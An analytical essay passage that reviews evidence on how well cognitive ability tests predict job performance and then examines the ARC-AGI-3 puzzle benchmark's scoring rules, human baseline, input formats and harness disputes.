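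In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain why they had lowered the estimate to 0.31 in a more technical paper a year earlier. Both figures come mainly from twentieth-century studies. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Sackett co-wrote an earlier version of that analysis, so the two lower estimates did not come from independent teams.

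| Estimate | Correlation | Variance explained | Pairs of workers in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early studies, uncorrected | 0.2 to 0.3 | 4 to 9% | 56 to 60 in 100 |
| Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | 0.51 | 26% | 67 in 100 |
| Sackett and colleagues (2022) | 0.31 | 10% | 60 in 100 |
| This century's studies, uncorrected | 0.16 | 3% | 55 in 100 |
| This century's studies, corrected | 0.22 | 5% | 57 in 100 |

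The last column assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves. Under the same assumption, a low correlation can still be useful to an employer with many applicants. If a firm hires the top-scoring 10% of its applicants, its recruits will perform 0.90 standard deviations above the average applicant if the correlation is 0.51, and 0.39 above if it is 0.22. Even the smaller gain may be worth the cost of a short test.

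### From 0.25 to 0.45

Two corrections raise the average correlation. The first is for errors in supervisors' ratings, the usual measure of job performance, because two supervisors often disagree about the same person. If part of a rating is noise, its correlation with test scores will understate the correlation between test scores and actual performance. The correction is

r₁ = r / √(reliability of the ratings)

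where r is the observed correlation. A reliability of 0.60 means that two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at 0.60. An observed correlation of 0.25 then becomes 0.25/√0.60, or about 0.32. Researchers who want to know how useful a test is in hiring do not make the same correction for errors in the test, because an employer has to use the scores as they are.

The second correction is for range restriction. Suppose a firm hires only people who score above 115 on a test. It can find out whether those who score 130 do better work than those who score 118, but it never sees the work of anybody who scored 90. Workers already hired vary less than applicants, and this lowers the correlation. If the firm hired on the test alone, the standard correction is

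r₂ = U · r₁ / √(1 + (U² − 1) · r₁²)

where U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the workers' scores. If the workers' standard deviation is 0.67 times the applicants', U is 1/0.67, or about 1.49. The corrected correlation is then 0.48/1.06, or about 0.45. Sackett and colleagues recommend correcting for the ratings first, because the reliability figure usually comes from workers already hired.

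The formula assumes that performance rises in a straight line with test scores over the whole range, including the scores of people no firm hired. Its results are also sensitive to its inputs. Each result below starts from the same observed correlation of 0.25.

| Workers' standard deviation as a share of applicants' | Rating reliability 0.60 | Rating reliability 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no restriction) | 0.32 | 0.28 |
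| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The same data can therefore imply that test scores explain 8 per cent of the variance in performance or 21 per cent.

Schmidt and Hunter used a reliability of about 0.60. John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor, who edited a 1989 report on employment testing for the US National Academy of Sciences, preferred 0.80. The choice depends largely on what counts as error. When one supervisor rates the same workers twice, the ratings correlate at about 0.86. Two supervisors agree less, but Murphy and DeShon, whom Richardson and Norgate cite, argue that this is not necessarily error. One head nurse may see how a nurse treats patients while another sees the paperwork, and both may be right. Still, either view alone is an imperfect measure of performance in the whole job. If the aim is to predict that performance, the lower reliability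 seems the better choice, even though the formula is meant for random error and the disagreement is not purely random.

In 2024 Foster and colleagues proposed judging selection tests only against the part of the variance in ratings that is due to the workers. *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do?* reports that the tests then explain more of the variance than even the most optimistic earlier estimates suggested. The method is close to applying the first correction with a lower reliability. If only a quarter of the variance in ratings were due to the workers, an observed correlation of 0.25 would be corrected to 0.50.

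### The dispute over range restriction

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula for range restriction but object to how researchers have applied it. A predictive study tests applicants and measures their performance later. A concurrent study tests people who already work for the firm. Normally only predictive studies record how much the applicants varied, so researchers applied the correction from those studies to both kinds. About 80 per cent of the studies were concurrent, and most of the workers in them had been hired through interviews, references and similar methods. According to Sackett and colleagues, such hiring restricts the range of test scores substantially only if the basis for hiring correlates with the test at about 0.70 or more, and different kinds of selection method seldom correlate above 0.50.

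The arithmetic supports them on this point. Suppose a firm hires the half of its applicants who do best in an interview, and interview scores correlate with test scores at 0.5. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the standard deviation of test scores among the people hired will be 92 per cent of that among all applicants. If the firm hires only the best tenth, the figure will be 89 per cent. For it to fall to 67 per cent when the firm hires the best half, the interview would have to correlate with the test at 0.93.

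Sackett and colleagues left this correction out because they had no sound estimate of the restriction in most of the old studies. Their 0.31 therefore corresponds to the worked example's 0.32, which the second correction then raises to 0.45.

In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) reply that researchers can measure how much the range has narrowed without knowing why. Most of the studies behind the 0.31 used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the US Employment Service gave to jobseekers. Its manual reports the standard deviation of every sample. Hunter compared these figures with the standard deviation of the whole working population and got a ratio of 0.67. Ones and Viswesvaran add that the range narrows through hiring, but also when firms dismiss weak recruits or promote strong workers, and sometimes because the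 best applicants turn down an offer.

Other critics agree. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* puts the typical ratio at about 0.70 for ability tests, compared with 0.90 for personality tests, so restriction may be a bigger problem for ability tests. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* questions the assumption that firms had seldom hired on anything similar to the test, because employers have long regarded ability as one of the best predictors of performance.

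The choice of comparison group affects the correction. The working population includes surgeons and shelf-stackers, but applicants for any one job are usually more alike. Ones and Viswesvaran cite evidence that the standard deviation among applicants is on average only 10 per cent smaller than in the general population. That would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.74 and lower the final result in the worked example from 0.45 to 0.42. If the 10 per cent figure holds for the GATB jobs, most of Hunter's correction remains.

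It would still be unclear why the workers were so much more alike than the applicants. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend the 0.67 but concede that nobody has a solid explanation for it. They doubt that people sort themselves into jobs by ability, because people judge their own ability poorly, and they found that only 4 per cent of the GATB studies covered jobs that required a degree. Both points weaken possible explanations for the low ratio.

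Ones and Viswesvaran also argue that concurrent studies must have about as much range restriction as predictive ones, because the two produce similar correlations. *GATB Validities*, a chapter of the 1989 report, does report similar correlations. In one of the two largest groups of jobs, the cognitive part of the battery correlated with the criterion at 0.29 in predictive studies and 0.24 in concurrent ones, and in the other at 0.20 in both. But the correlations would also be similar if neither kind of study had much range restriction. The committee did not know which of the predictive studies came from firms that had used the battery to hire.

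Cucina and Hayes suggest that the higher and lower estimates could each be right for a different use of the test. Careers advisers used the GATB to help unemployed people find suitable work, and those people were probably a fair cross-section of the workforce. An adviser predicting how well one of them would do in a given job needs the correlation for the whole workforce. An employer choosing among its own applicants needs the correlation for that narrower group, which may be lower.

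### Ratings, sales and hands-on tests

All the corrections start from supervisors' ratings, so they cannot correct for ratings that measure the wrong thing. Richardson and Norgate cite studies in which a worker's height, attractiveness, age or ethnicity influenced the ratings. In another study, scores on work samples, in which people carry out part of a job, had a correlation of only 0.26 with measures of job performance, mostly supervisors' ratings.

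The most striking case is the study of salespeople mentioned earlier, in which test scores explained 16 per cent of the differences in supervisors' ratings (a correlation of 0.40) but only about 0.2 per cent of the differences in sales (0.04). Luck and good territories affect sales, but such random variation cannot explain the gap. Even if the sales figures had a reliability of 0.25, correcting for it would raise the correlation with sales only to 0.08. The two correlations don't show whether supervisors were rating useful work that sales figures miss, such as training new staff, or were simply impressed by people who seemed clever.

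Cucina and Hayes present contrary evidence from Project A, a large US Army study from the 1980s. After correction for range restriction, ability correlated at only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers, but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency (0.47 before correction). Some of the higher correlation may come from a shared test format, because the proficiency measure included written tests of job knowledge, which resemble ability tests.

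The better comparison is with hands-on tests, in which a soldier might repair a broken radio while an observer checks off each step. Cucina and Hayes recalculated some of Hunter's data and found an average correlation of 0.49 between ability and hands-on performance in 11 samples, compared with 0.27 between ability and supervisors' ratings in 12 samples. They corrected both figures for unreliability but did not apply the disputed correction for range restriction, so the difference does not depend on it.

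Sackett and colleagues reply that a hands-on test measures maximum performance. Most people will try hard for an hour while somebody watches them, but effort and reliability matter more over a year. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the hands-on tests measured only maximum performance, because people may not try their hardest in a test they know is only for research. In Project A, temperament also correlated more strongly with two measures of proficiency (about 0.25) than with the ratings (0.18). This would be surprising if everybody had been making a full effort.

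Ability tests thus seem better at predicting whether people can carry out a task than how well they do the job from week to week. This would also explain a result that Cucina and Hayes consider paradoxical. Reasoning ability correlated at 0.27 with accuracy in firing a handgun at a stationary target, higher than the 0.23 that Sackett and colleagues report for overall job performance in studies from this century. Cucina and Hayes take this as a sign that ratings don't fully capture job performance, but target shooting is also a short exercise with an exact score, unlike most jobs.

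### Mixed tests, old data and anxiety

Richardson and Norgate also question whether the meta-analyses should have treated IQ tests, reading tests, memory tests, university entrance exams and military test batteries as measures of the same ability. This variety need not trouble an employer, because if many different tests all predict performance to some extent, the relation is less likely to be a quirk of one test. It is a bigger problem for anyone who cites the correlation as proof that IQ tests measure intelligence, because it leaves unclear what the tests have in common.

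The age of the data is a more serious weakness. Some studies in the European meta-analyses date from the 1920s, and most predate the 1970s. Richardson and Norgate point to lower correlations in the 264 GATB studies done after Hunter's original 515. *GATB Validities* confirms the fall, but it was modest for the cognitive part of the battery, from 0.25 to 0.21. The correlations for the perception and coordination parts fell much further, from 0.25 to 0.17 and 0.13 respectively.

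Richardson and Norgate also state that the newer correlations were only 0.06 to 0.07 after a correction for sampling error alone. These figures cannot be right, because correcting for sampling error reduces the estimated spread of the true correlations but does not lower their average. Richardson and Norgate's own table gives uncorrected averages of 0.15 to 0.25 for the same studies.

A proposed rival explanation for the correlation between IQ scores and job performance is that confidence, motivation and anxiety affect people both in tests and at work. These could produce a correlation even if the ability itself made no difference. In one study, the correlation between test anxiety and test performance was −0.33. In another, scores predicted later life outcomes significantly less well after researchers adjusted for how hard people had tried on the test.

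Anxiety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it also correlated with job performance at −0.33 and were the only link between test scores and performance, the correlation between them would be 0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.11, less than half of 0.25. Several such influences together could account for more. Whatever explains the correlation, someone who is anxious in tests but calm at work will get a forecast that is too low.

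Job performance also depends on the workplace. Groysberg followed more than a thousand star analysts on Wall Street and found that those who moved to another firm tended to suffer an immediate and lasting decline in performance. Their ability presumably stayed the same, so part of what had looked like individual performance came from their colleagues and their old firm's support, which no test of an applicant can measure.

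### Complex jobs and newer studies

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson, whom Richardson and Norgate quote, considers it especially important that ability tests predict performance better in more complex jobs. This may be because a worker who feeds corn cobs into a husking machine has few decisions to make, while a manager faces new problems every week. Ones and Viswesvaran report the following correlations from 425 GATB studies.

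| Type of job | Uncorrected | Corrected, assuming firms hired on the test | Corrected, assuming they hired on something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Complex machine set-up | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Technical and skilled | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Semiskilled | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The pattern appears before any correction, which is a good argument for Gottfredson's view. Ones and Viswesvaran recommend the figures in the last column, which come from a newer formula for firms that chose employees by something other than the test. For professional and managerial jobs, test scores explain about 10 per cent of the variance before correction and 55 per cent after correction with that formula.

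The newer GATB studies support Gottfredson less clearly. In broad groups of high-, medium- and low-complexity jobs, the uncorrected correlations were 0.25, 0.21 and 0.18, so the order held but the differences were smaller than before. For precision set-up jobs, which are among the most complex, the correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.15. Richardson and Norgate suggest another reason for whatever pattern remains. Complex jobs tend to offer better working conditions, so more people in them may work to the best of their ability.

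This century's lower correlations are surprising if ability matters more in complex jobs. Cucina and Hayes point out that manufacturing has declined and much of today's work requires more knowledge, which should have raised the correlation. Sackett and colleagues mention the hypothesis that employers now judge performance more broadly and give more weight to teamwork, which depends less on ability.

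Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that the newer evidence is biased because, by 2000, the value of ability tests seemed so well established that researchers mainly published results that contradicted it or promoted a rival test. They offered no evidence of this bias, and they had seen only a conference poster and a short summary of an early version of the meta-analysis. Selective publication can also make tests look more predictive than they are. Richardson and Norgate cite an analysis of four test publishers' manuals, which found that two of the publishers tended to report only statistically significant correlations.

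Disagreement about range restriction cannot explain all of the fall. Applying the two corrections from the worked example to the newer studies' uncorrected correlation of 0.16, with a reliability of 0.60 and a ratio of 0.67, gives about 0.30. That is well below 0.51, even though these assumptions favour the tests. This calculation uses the standard formula, and the newer formula would give a higher figure.

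*A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) offers an explanation that draws on both sides. It analysed 649 correlations from four periods and compared how much applicants for the same occupation differed from one another at different times. Applicants had become more alike, which Steel and Fariborzi attribute to the spread of higher education. If a firm considers only graduates, universities have already done much of the sorting by ability, so a test can add less. In the most extreme comparison, the variance that test scores explained fell from 42.3 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Corrections for range restriction are now minimal in about three-quarters of cases, provided that researchers compare workers with recent applicants for the same occupation.

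If this explanation is right, ability may matter as much as ever at work, but employers learn less about applicants by testing it. Steel and Fariborzi consider degrees a very inefficient substitute for testing, since years at university cost far more than an hour-long test.

People still disagree about whether employers should use intelligence tests. Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, were the best single predictor of job performance on average, with a correlation of 0.42. Tests of job knowledge came next, at 0.40. The researchers also compared a combination of six selection methods with and without the ability test. Leaving the test out lowered the correlation with performance from 0.66 to 0.46 under the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the revised ones. *Insights From an Updated Personnel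 Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) also concludes that leaving out ability tests generally reduces accuracy little or not at all.

Cucina and Hayes object that a firm may be testing ability without realising it. They calculate that job knowledge and general ability correlate at about 0.50, so an employer who replaces an ability test with a knowledge test still selects partly on ability. They have a fair point about why knowledge tests predict performance, but it does not show that the firm also needs a separate ability test.

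Several scholars who had replied to Sackett and colleagues, including Ones, Viswesvaran, Cucina and Hayes, wrote about the subject again in September 2025. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) supports the continued use of these tests in hiring and admissions. In 2026, the main estimates still range from 0.22 in recent studies to more than 0.7 for the most complex jobs in older studies.

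### Do the tests predict equally well for everyone?

*Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, another chapter of the 1989 report, examines whether the GATB predicted job performance equally well for Black and nonminority workers. It covers 72 studies with at least 50 workers from each group. The average correlation between scores and job performance was 0.12 for the 6,290 Black workers and 0.19 for the 11,923 nonminority workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or less, so the scores were almost no help in predicting which of them would do better.

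A lower correlation does not by itself mean that the forecasts are too low, so the committee also compared forecasts based on all the workers in a study with forecasts based on the Black workers alone. For a Black worker with an average score for that group, the forecast based on all workers was typically 0.13 standard deviations of the performance ratings higher. For one who scored a standard deviation above that average, it was 0.18 higher. By Cleary's definition, the test was slightly biased in favour of Black workers.

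Millsap showed that measurement error in a test can produce a gap of this kind between groups with different average scores, but it probably explains only a small part of the gap here. Suppose the groups differ by one standard deviation in ability, the test has a reliability of 0.8, and each standard deviation of ability adds 0.2 standard deviations to the ratings. The gap due to error would then be 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) × 1, or 0.04 standard deviations. The typical gap between the two groups' forecast lines was about 0.24.

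Biased ratings are another possible cause, because a fair forecast will look too high if supervisors underrate Black workers. The chapter describes a review of 74 studies in which White raters gave the average White worker a higher rating than 64 per cent of Black workers. Black raters, who took part in 14 of the studies, gave the average Black worker a higher rating than 67 per cent of White workers. A second review, of 53 studies, compared ratings with more objective measures such as attendance, accidents and units produced. The differences between Black and White workers were almost the same on both kinds of measure, so supervisor bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference in ratings. However, the objective measures can also be biased if workers from different groups get different shifts or machines.

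Black and White workers differed much less in job performance than in test scores. Black workers typically scored about one standard deviation lower on the GATB, while the second review's results correspond to a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations in job performance. On ability tests in general, Sackett and colleagues put the gap between Black and White test takers at 0.79 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, if half of the White applicants pass a test, only about 21 per cent of the Black applicants will. Such a large effect on hiring is hard to justify with a correlation of 0.12, even though the forecasts are not too low on average.

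The committee found that the correlations differed little between men and women. In the two largest groups of jobs, they averaged 0.24 and 0.20 for men and 0.25 and 0.22 for women, although the figures for men and women came from partly different studies. Differences between countries may be larger. Richardson and Norgate cite research showing substantially weaker correlations in other parts of the world, including China and the Middle East, than in the United States and Europe.

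### The second condition when every test taker is human

Chen's second condition, that people who do well on a test should also tend to do well outside it, holds in its weakest form for ability tests and job performance. All the average correlations above are positive, so the higher scorer is more likely than not to be the better worker. How much more likely depends partly on who is being compared. With the figures in the worked example, a correlation of 0.45 across the whole workforce means that the higher scorer is the better worker in 65 pairs out of 100. For recent applicants to the same firm, the corrected estimate of 0.22 implies 57 pairs out of 100. Those applicants are more alike, so the percentage can be lower even if the scores measure ability equally well in both groups.

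Even with a reliable average, a particular employer would not know what to expect, because the correlation between ability and performance varies between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate from the older data that it lies between about 0.13 and 0.49 in the middle 80 per cent of settings. An employer using scores to pick the better of two workers would be right 54 times in 100 at the bottom of that range and 66 times at the top. To estimate its own correlation, a firm has to compare its workers' scores with their later performance in a large sample. With 70 workers, about the average in the older studies, a firm whose true correlation was 0.22 could easily measure anything from zero to 0.43.

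## Does the format of the input decide the result? The ARC-AGI-3 games

Job applicants who take the same hiring test normally get the questions in the same form, but people and AI systems often get the same test in different forms, which could affect who does better. This question arises with the ARC-AGI-3 games, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) released as a benchmark in March 2026.

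The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small puzzle games. Each is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what their keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

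François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, regards intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The foundation therefore scores AI systems on how few actions they need compared with people.

### How the score works

For each level that a system finishes,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system took. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. A system that takes 20 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 40 scores (20/40)², or 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 4 per cent. An unfinished level scores nothing. The foundation squares the ratio because it thought that half marks for twice the actions would be too generous. A system that needs fewer actions than the baseline can earn up to 115 per cent on a level. (The formula printed in the technical report would allow 132 per cent, because it squares the limit of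 1.15 as well, but the text gives 115.)

Later levels count for more. Each level's weight is its number, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. A system that finishes only the first four levels of such a game, with twice the baseline number of actions, gets 25 per cent of 10/21, or about 12 per cent for the game, although it has finished two-thirds of the levels. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so a system can't make up for failing the last level by using fewer actions on the others. The total score is the average over all the games.

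Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason at any length, or simulate hundreds of routes before pressing a key, without lowering its score. Thinking doesn't lower people's scores either, but they had to stop after 30 minutes. For AI systems, the foundation limits actions, ending the attempt when a system has used five times the human median on a level. This limit has little effect on the system's score, because finishing the level after that point would have earned less than 4 per cent.

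The score does not take cost into account either, though the foundation publishes the costs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one official run of that model over 55 games cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. Human participants cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, which this run far exceeded.

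Whether a test should count actions depends on what the system will be used for. A chemist whose experiments take a week each would pay for more computing to avoid one experiment. A company that wants software to process invoices has to pay for the computing, but has no reason to care how many keys the software presses.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people (486 according to the technical report). They attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco and were paid about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize recruited members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Participants had never seen a game before playing it and had one attempt at each.

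Participants earned money for finishing a game, however many moves they took, so they may have been able to play more efficiently than the baseline shows. The foundation excluded sessions from participants who rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones, apparently to collect more bonuses.

Success rates varied widely from game to game. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The foundation's figures for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42 per cent). In 15 of the games, more than half of the players failed.

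ARC Prize describes the benchmark as 100 per cent solvable by humans because at least two people finished each game, which was a condition for including it. The foundation tested 414 candidate games, usually on about ten people each, and revised or dropped those that were too hard. The figure therefore means that a small group can finish all the games between them, not that a typical person can.

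The technical report compares this figure with the scores of AI systems, all below 1 per cent at the time. But the human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure measures efficiency in a single run. If people had been scored in the same way as the AI systems, they would have done much worse than 100 per cent. In the game ka59, for example, three of the ten players finished all seven levels, one finished six, one finished five, two finished one, and three finished none. Even if they had all matched the baseline on every level they finished, they would have averaged 44 per cent. That is still far above 1 per cent, so the gap in March was real, but it was smaller than the difference between the two figures.

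The baseline for each level comes only from people who finished it. It was originally the second-best player's number of actions, but the foundation later changed it to the median, partly because luck could affect the best results. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of actions out of reach, however well the person played afterwards. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 50 actions. The old baseline would be 24 and the new one is 30, so a system that takes 48 actions now scores 39 per cent instead of 25.

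At the same time, the foundation raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, so that excellent play on other levels could make up for one poor level. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. A total of 100 per cent now means roughly that a system finished every level as efficiently as the median person who finished that level.

### A picture for people, numbers for models

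ARC Prize states that people and AI "received identical information". Both were told which actions were available, but not that the game came from ARC Prize. Critics object that people saw a coloured picture while models received numbers.

The foundation's documentation supports the critics' factual claims. According to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, an AI agent receives the game state as structured text, with each grid cell given as a whole number from 0 to 15. *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, which describes the official testing software, explains how models should write their moves and does not mention images. The testing policy also accepts models that cannot process images. GPT-6 Astra's notes from the games refer to colours by number, as in a plan to extend the "color-8" mechanism, which fits this account.

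The controls also differ. A model names its move as "ACTION1" or "ACTION2", whereas a person playing in the foundation's interface can press the up or down arrow. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the effects vary from game to game, but ACTION1 corresponds to "up". The arrow on the key therefore gives people a hint about what the move does, which the name "ACTION1" doesn't provide.

The foundation's claim is still true in the sense that both forms contain the same information about the board, since software can turn the picture into numbers and back without losing anything. But a person sees at a glance that a red square is next to a blue wall. In the numerical version, a cell and the one directly below it are 64 numbers apart, and the reader has to work out that they touch. People would surely do worse if they had to play from a printout of 4,096 numbers, with a new printout after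 every move, and we would blame the printout rather than their intelligence. This is again the distinction between competence and performance, and only an experiment can show how much the form matters to a model.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) describes a small test, run on 12 October 2026, that gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the game ls20 in four forms with the same instructions each time. The last column below shows the scores the formula gives for Banwait's results, with a human baseline of 10.

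| What the model received | Actions | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|
| The grid as numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing | 0% |
| An image | 12 to 24 | 17 to 69% |
| An image and a description of the board's structure | 12 | 69% |
| An image, a description and the ability to run code | 6 | 115% |
| People, for comparison | About 10 | 100% |

The official rules would have stopped the first attempt after about 50 actions. When given an image, the same model finished the level and eventually beat the human baseline. If this result is typical, a low official score may be a poor measure of such a model's ability to work out a game's rules.

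This result may not be typical. Banwait ran each form only once, on one level, and gives two of the results as ranges, which are hard to interpret for single runs. The level is also the introductory one, with a weight of 1 out of 28 in a game with seven levels. Running code also gives the model a tool, so the final improvement is not purely an effect of format.

Banwait also tried a harder level of the same game. With screenshots alone, the model ran out of actions before finishing the level. When Banwait added an explanation of what each object did and how the game worked, the model finished in six actions. Banwait concludes that the model could plan and had failed because it misperceived the board. But the explanation also gave the model the rules that players are supposed to discover, so it may have failed because it couldn't work them out, rather than because it misperceived the board.

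A larger comparison in the same paper found a much smaller effect. Banwait built a complete agent that could run code, and tested it on the 25 public games with and without an automatic description of the board. The agent averaged 63.5 per cent with the description and 59.4 per cent without. The test did not compare pictures with numbers, and an agent that can run code could have worked out much of the description for itself. Still, the small difference suggests that results from one level of ls20 do not reliably predict results on whole games.

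ARC Prize thinks that receiving the grid as numbers is not what holds models back, because of a result from the game tr87. In one version of the game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent in the official set-up and 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University, though it received the game in the same format both times. The numbers therefore contain enough information for a model to win. But the Duke harness let the model run programs on its record of the game, and a few lines of code can find shapes that are hard to spot in a list of numbers. The result therefore does not show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid unaided.

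GPT-6 Astra's scores are better evidence, because the official tests give models no code tools by default. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a nearly perfect score without screenshots, although the company measured it itself, presumably on the public games. Receiving the games as numbers may well have lowered earlier models' scores, but a strong model can now get almost everything right in that format.

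### Why the foundation excluded harnesses

When the benchmark came out, the foundation tested every model in the same minimal set-up. The foundation told each model that it was playing a game and should try to win, and carried the model's whole reply over to the next turn. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50 per cent. Purpose-built harnesses could appear only on a separate community ranking.

The foundation's main reason was that a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. As an extreme example, it released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human players' moves. A subtler harness might include strategies for this type of game or tools chosen to suit it. The same problem arose with the Monash program's IQ scores. The foundation also points out that its human participants had no training, strategy advice or tools, and it thinks a general intelligence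 should manage under the same conditions.

The foundation supports this with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses, showed them only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on all 25. The Duke harness did extremely well on a version of tr87 but scored 0 per cent on bp35. The foundation concludes that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to new ones.

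This evidence is weaker than the foundation suggests. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the designers had seen, so the harness helped a great deal with one new game, tr87, and not at all with another, bp35. Only 2 of 14 people finished bp35.

### The critics' reply

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that benchmarks rarely measure a model alone, because scores also depend on the tester's choice of settings, instructions and harness. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 per cent on the official test.

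The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol lost any theory of the game that it had not written into its reply. OpenAI turned on two general settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarises older material when the record gets too long. With both on, Sol's score on the public games tripled and its output fell to a sixth.

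The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's new score as 38.3 per cent and the official score of Anthropic's Opus 5 as 30.2 per cent. OpenAI used the public games, while ARC Prize's official scores come from private ones, so the comparison does not show that Sol was better.

According to The Decoder, Chollet responded that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, remain unacceptable. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

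ARC Prize now publishes results for two official harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising older material. The choice of harness made a large difference for GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The lowest Provider Adapter score came from a run with reasoning effort set to "none".

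TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Those scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7.

Of the official harnesses, the Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, because every model works under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because a harness that discards a model's reasoning after every move gives it a handicap that no human participant had. The Provider Adapter may still be somewhat generous to the model, since the people had no notepad and had to rely on memory.

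With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize found that once the best models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, it had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

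Other researchers defend the purpose-built harnesses that Chollet still excludes. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes a model write its theory of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan with it. Whenever a move has an unexpected result, the harness stops and lets the model revise its theory. Four configurations of Anthropic and OpenAI models scored between 1.2 and 20.2 per cent on the public games in the bare official set-up, and between 86.1 and 99.2 per cent with Schema. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models already had the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but needed the right harness to use it.

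Schema contains no solutions to particular games, and the model writes the programs itself. But people supplied the idea of testing a theory against past observations, which is part of what the foundation wants to measure. When Zeng and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines, replacing the program with a theory in ordinary prose lowered the score from 72.9 to 58.8 per cent, and removing the check on each move lowered it to 52.4. The harness was clearly responsible for part of the score in those runs.

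Better models seem to need less of this help. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of an agent, all able to run code, on the public games. Switching to a better model often raised the score more than switching to a better version of the agent. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level even with the simplest version, which only had to keep a written description of the game. It used 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov cautions that Sol is newer than the public games, so contamination could have helped it.

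### Three kinds of score

Scores from different sets of games aren't comparable, though people often quote them as if they were. The official ranking of general-purpose models uses 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps off the internet but has to send to the companies whose models it tests. Anybody can study the 25 public games, and scores on them are mostly self-reported. A separate competition on Kaggle uses hidden games and limits the hardware. GPT-6 Astra's two scores, from September 2026, were each a record for its harness when ARC Prize published them.

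| Games | Conditions | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (official) | Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| Semi-private (official) | Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| Semi-private (official) | Standard harness | Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| Semi-private (official) | Standard harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
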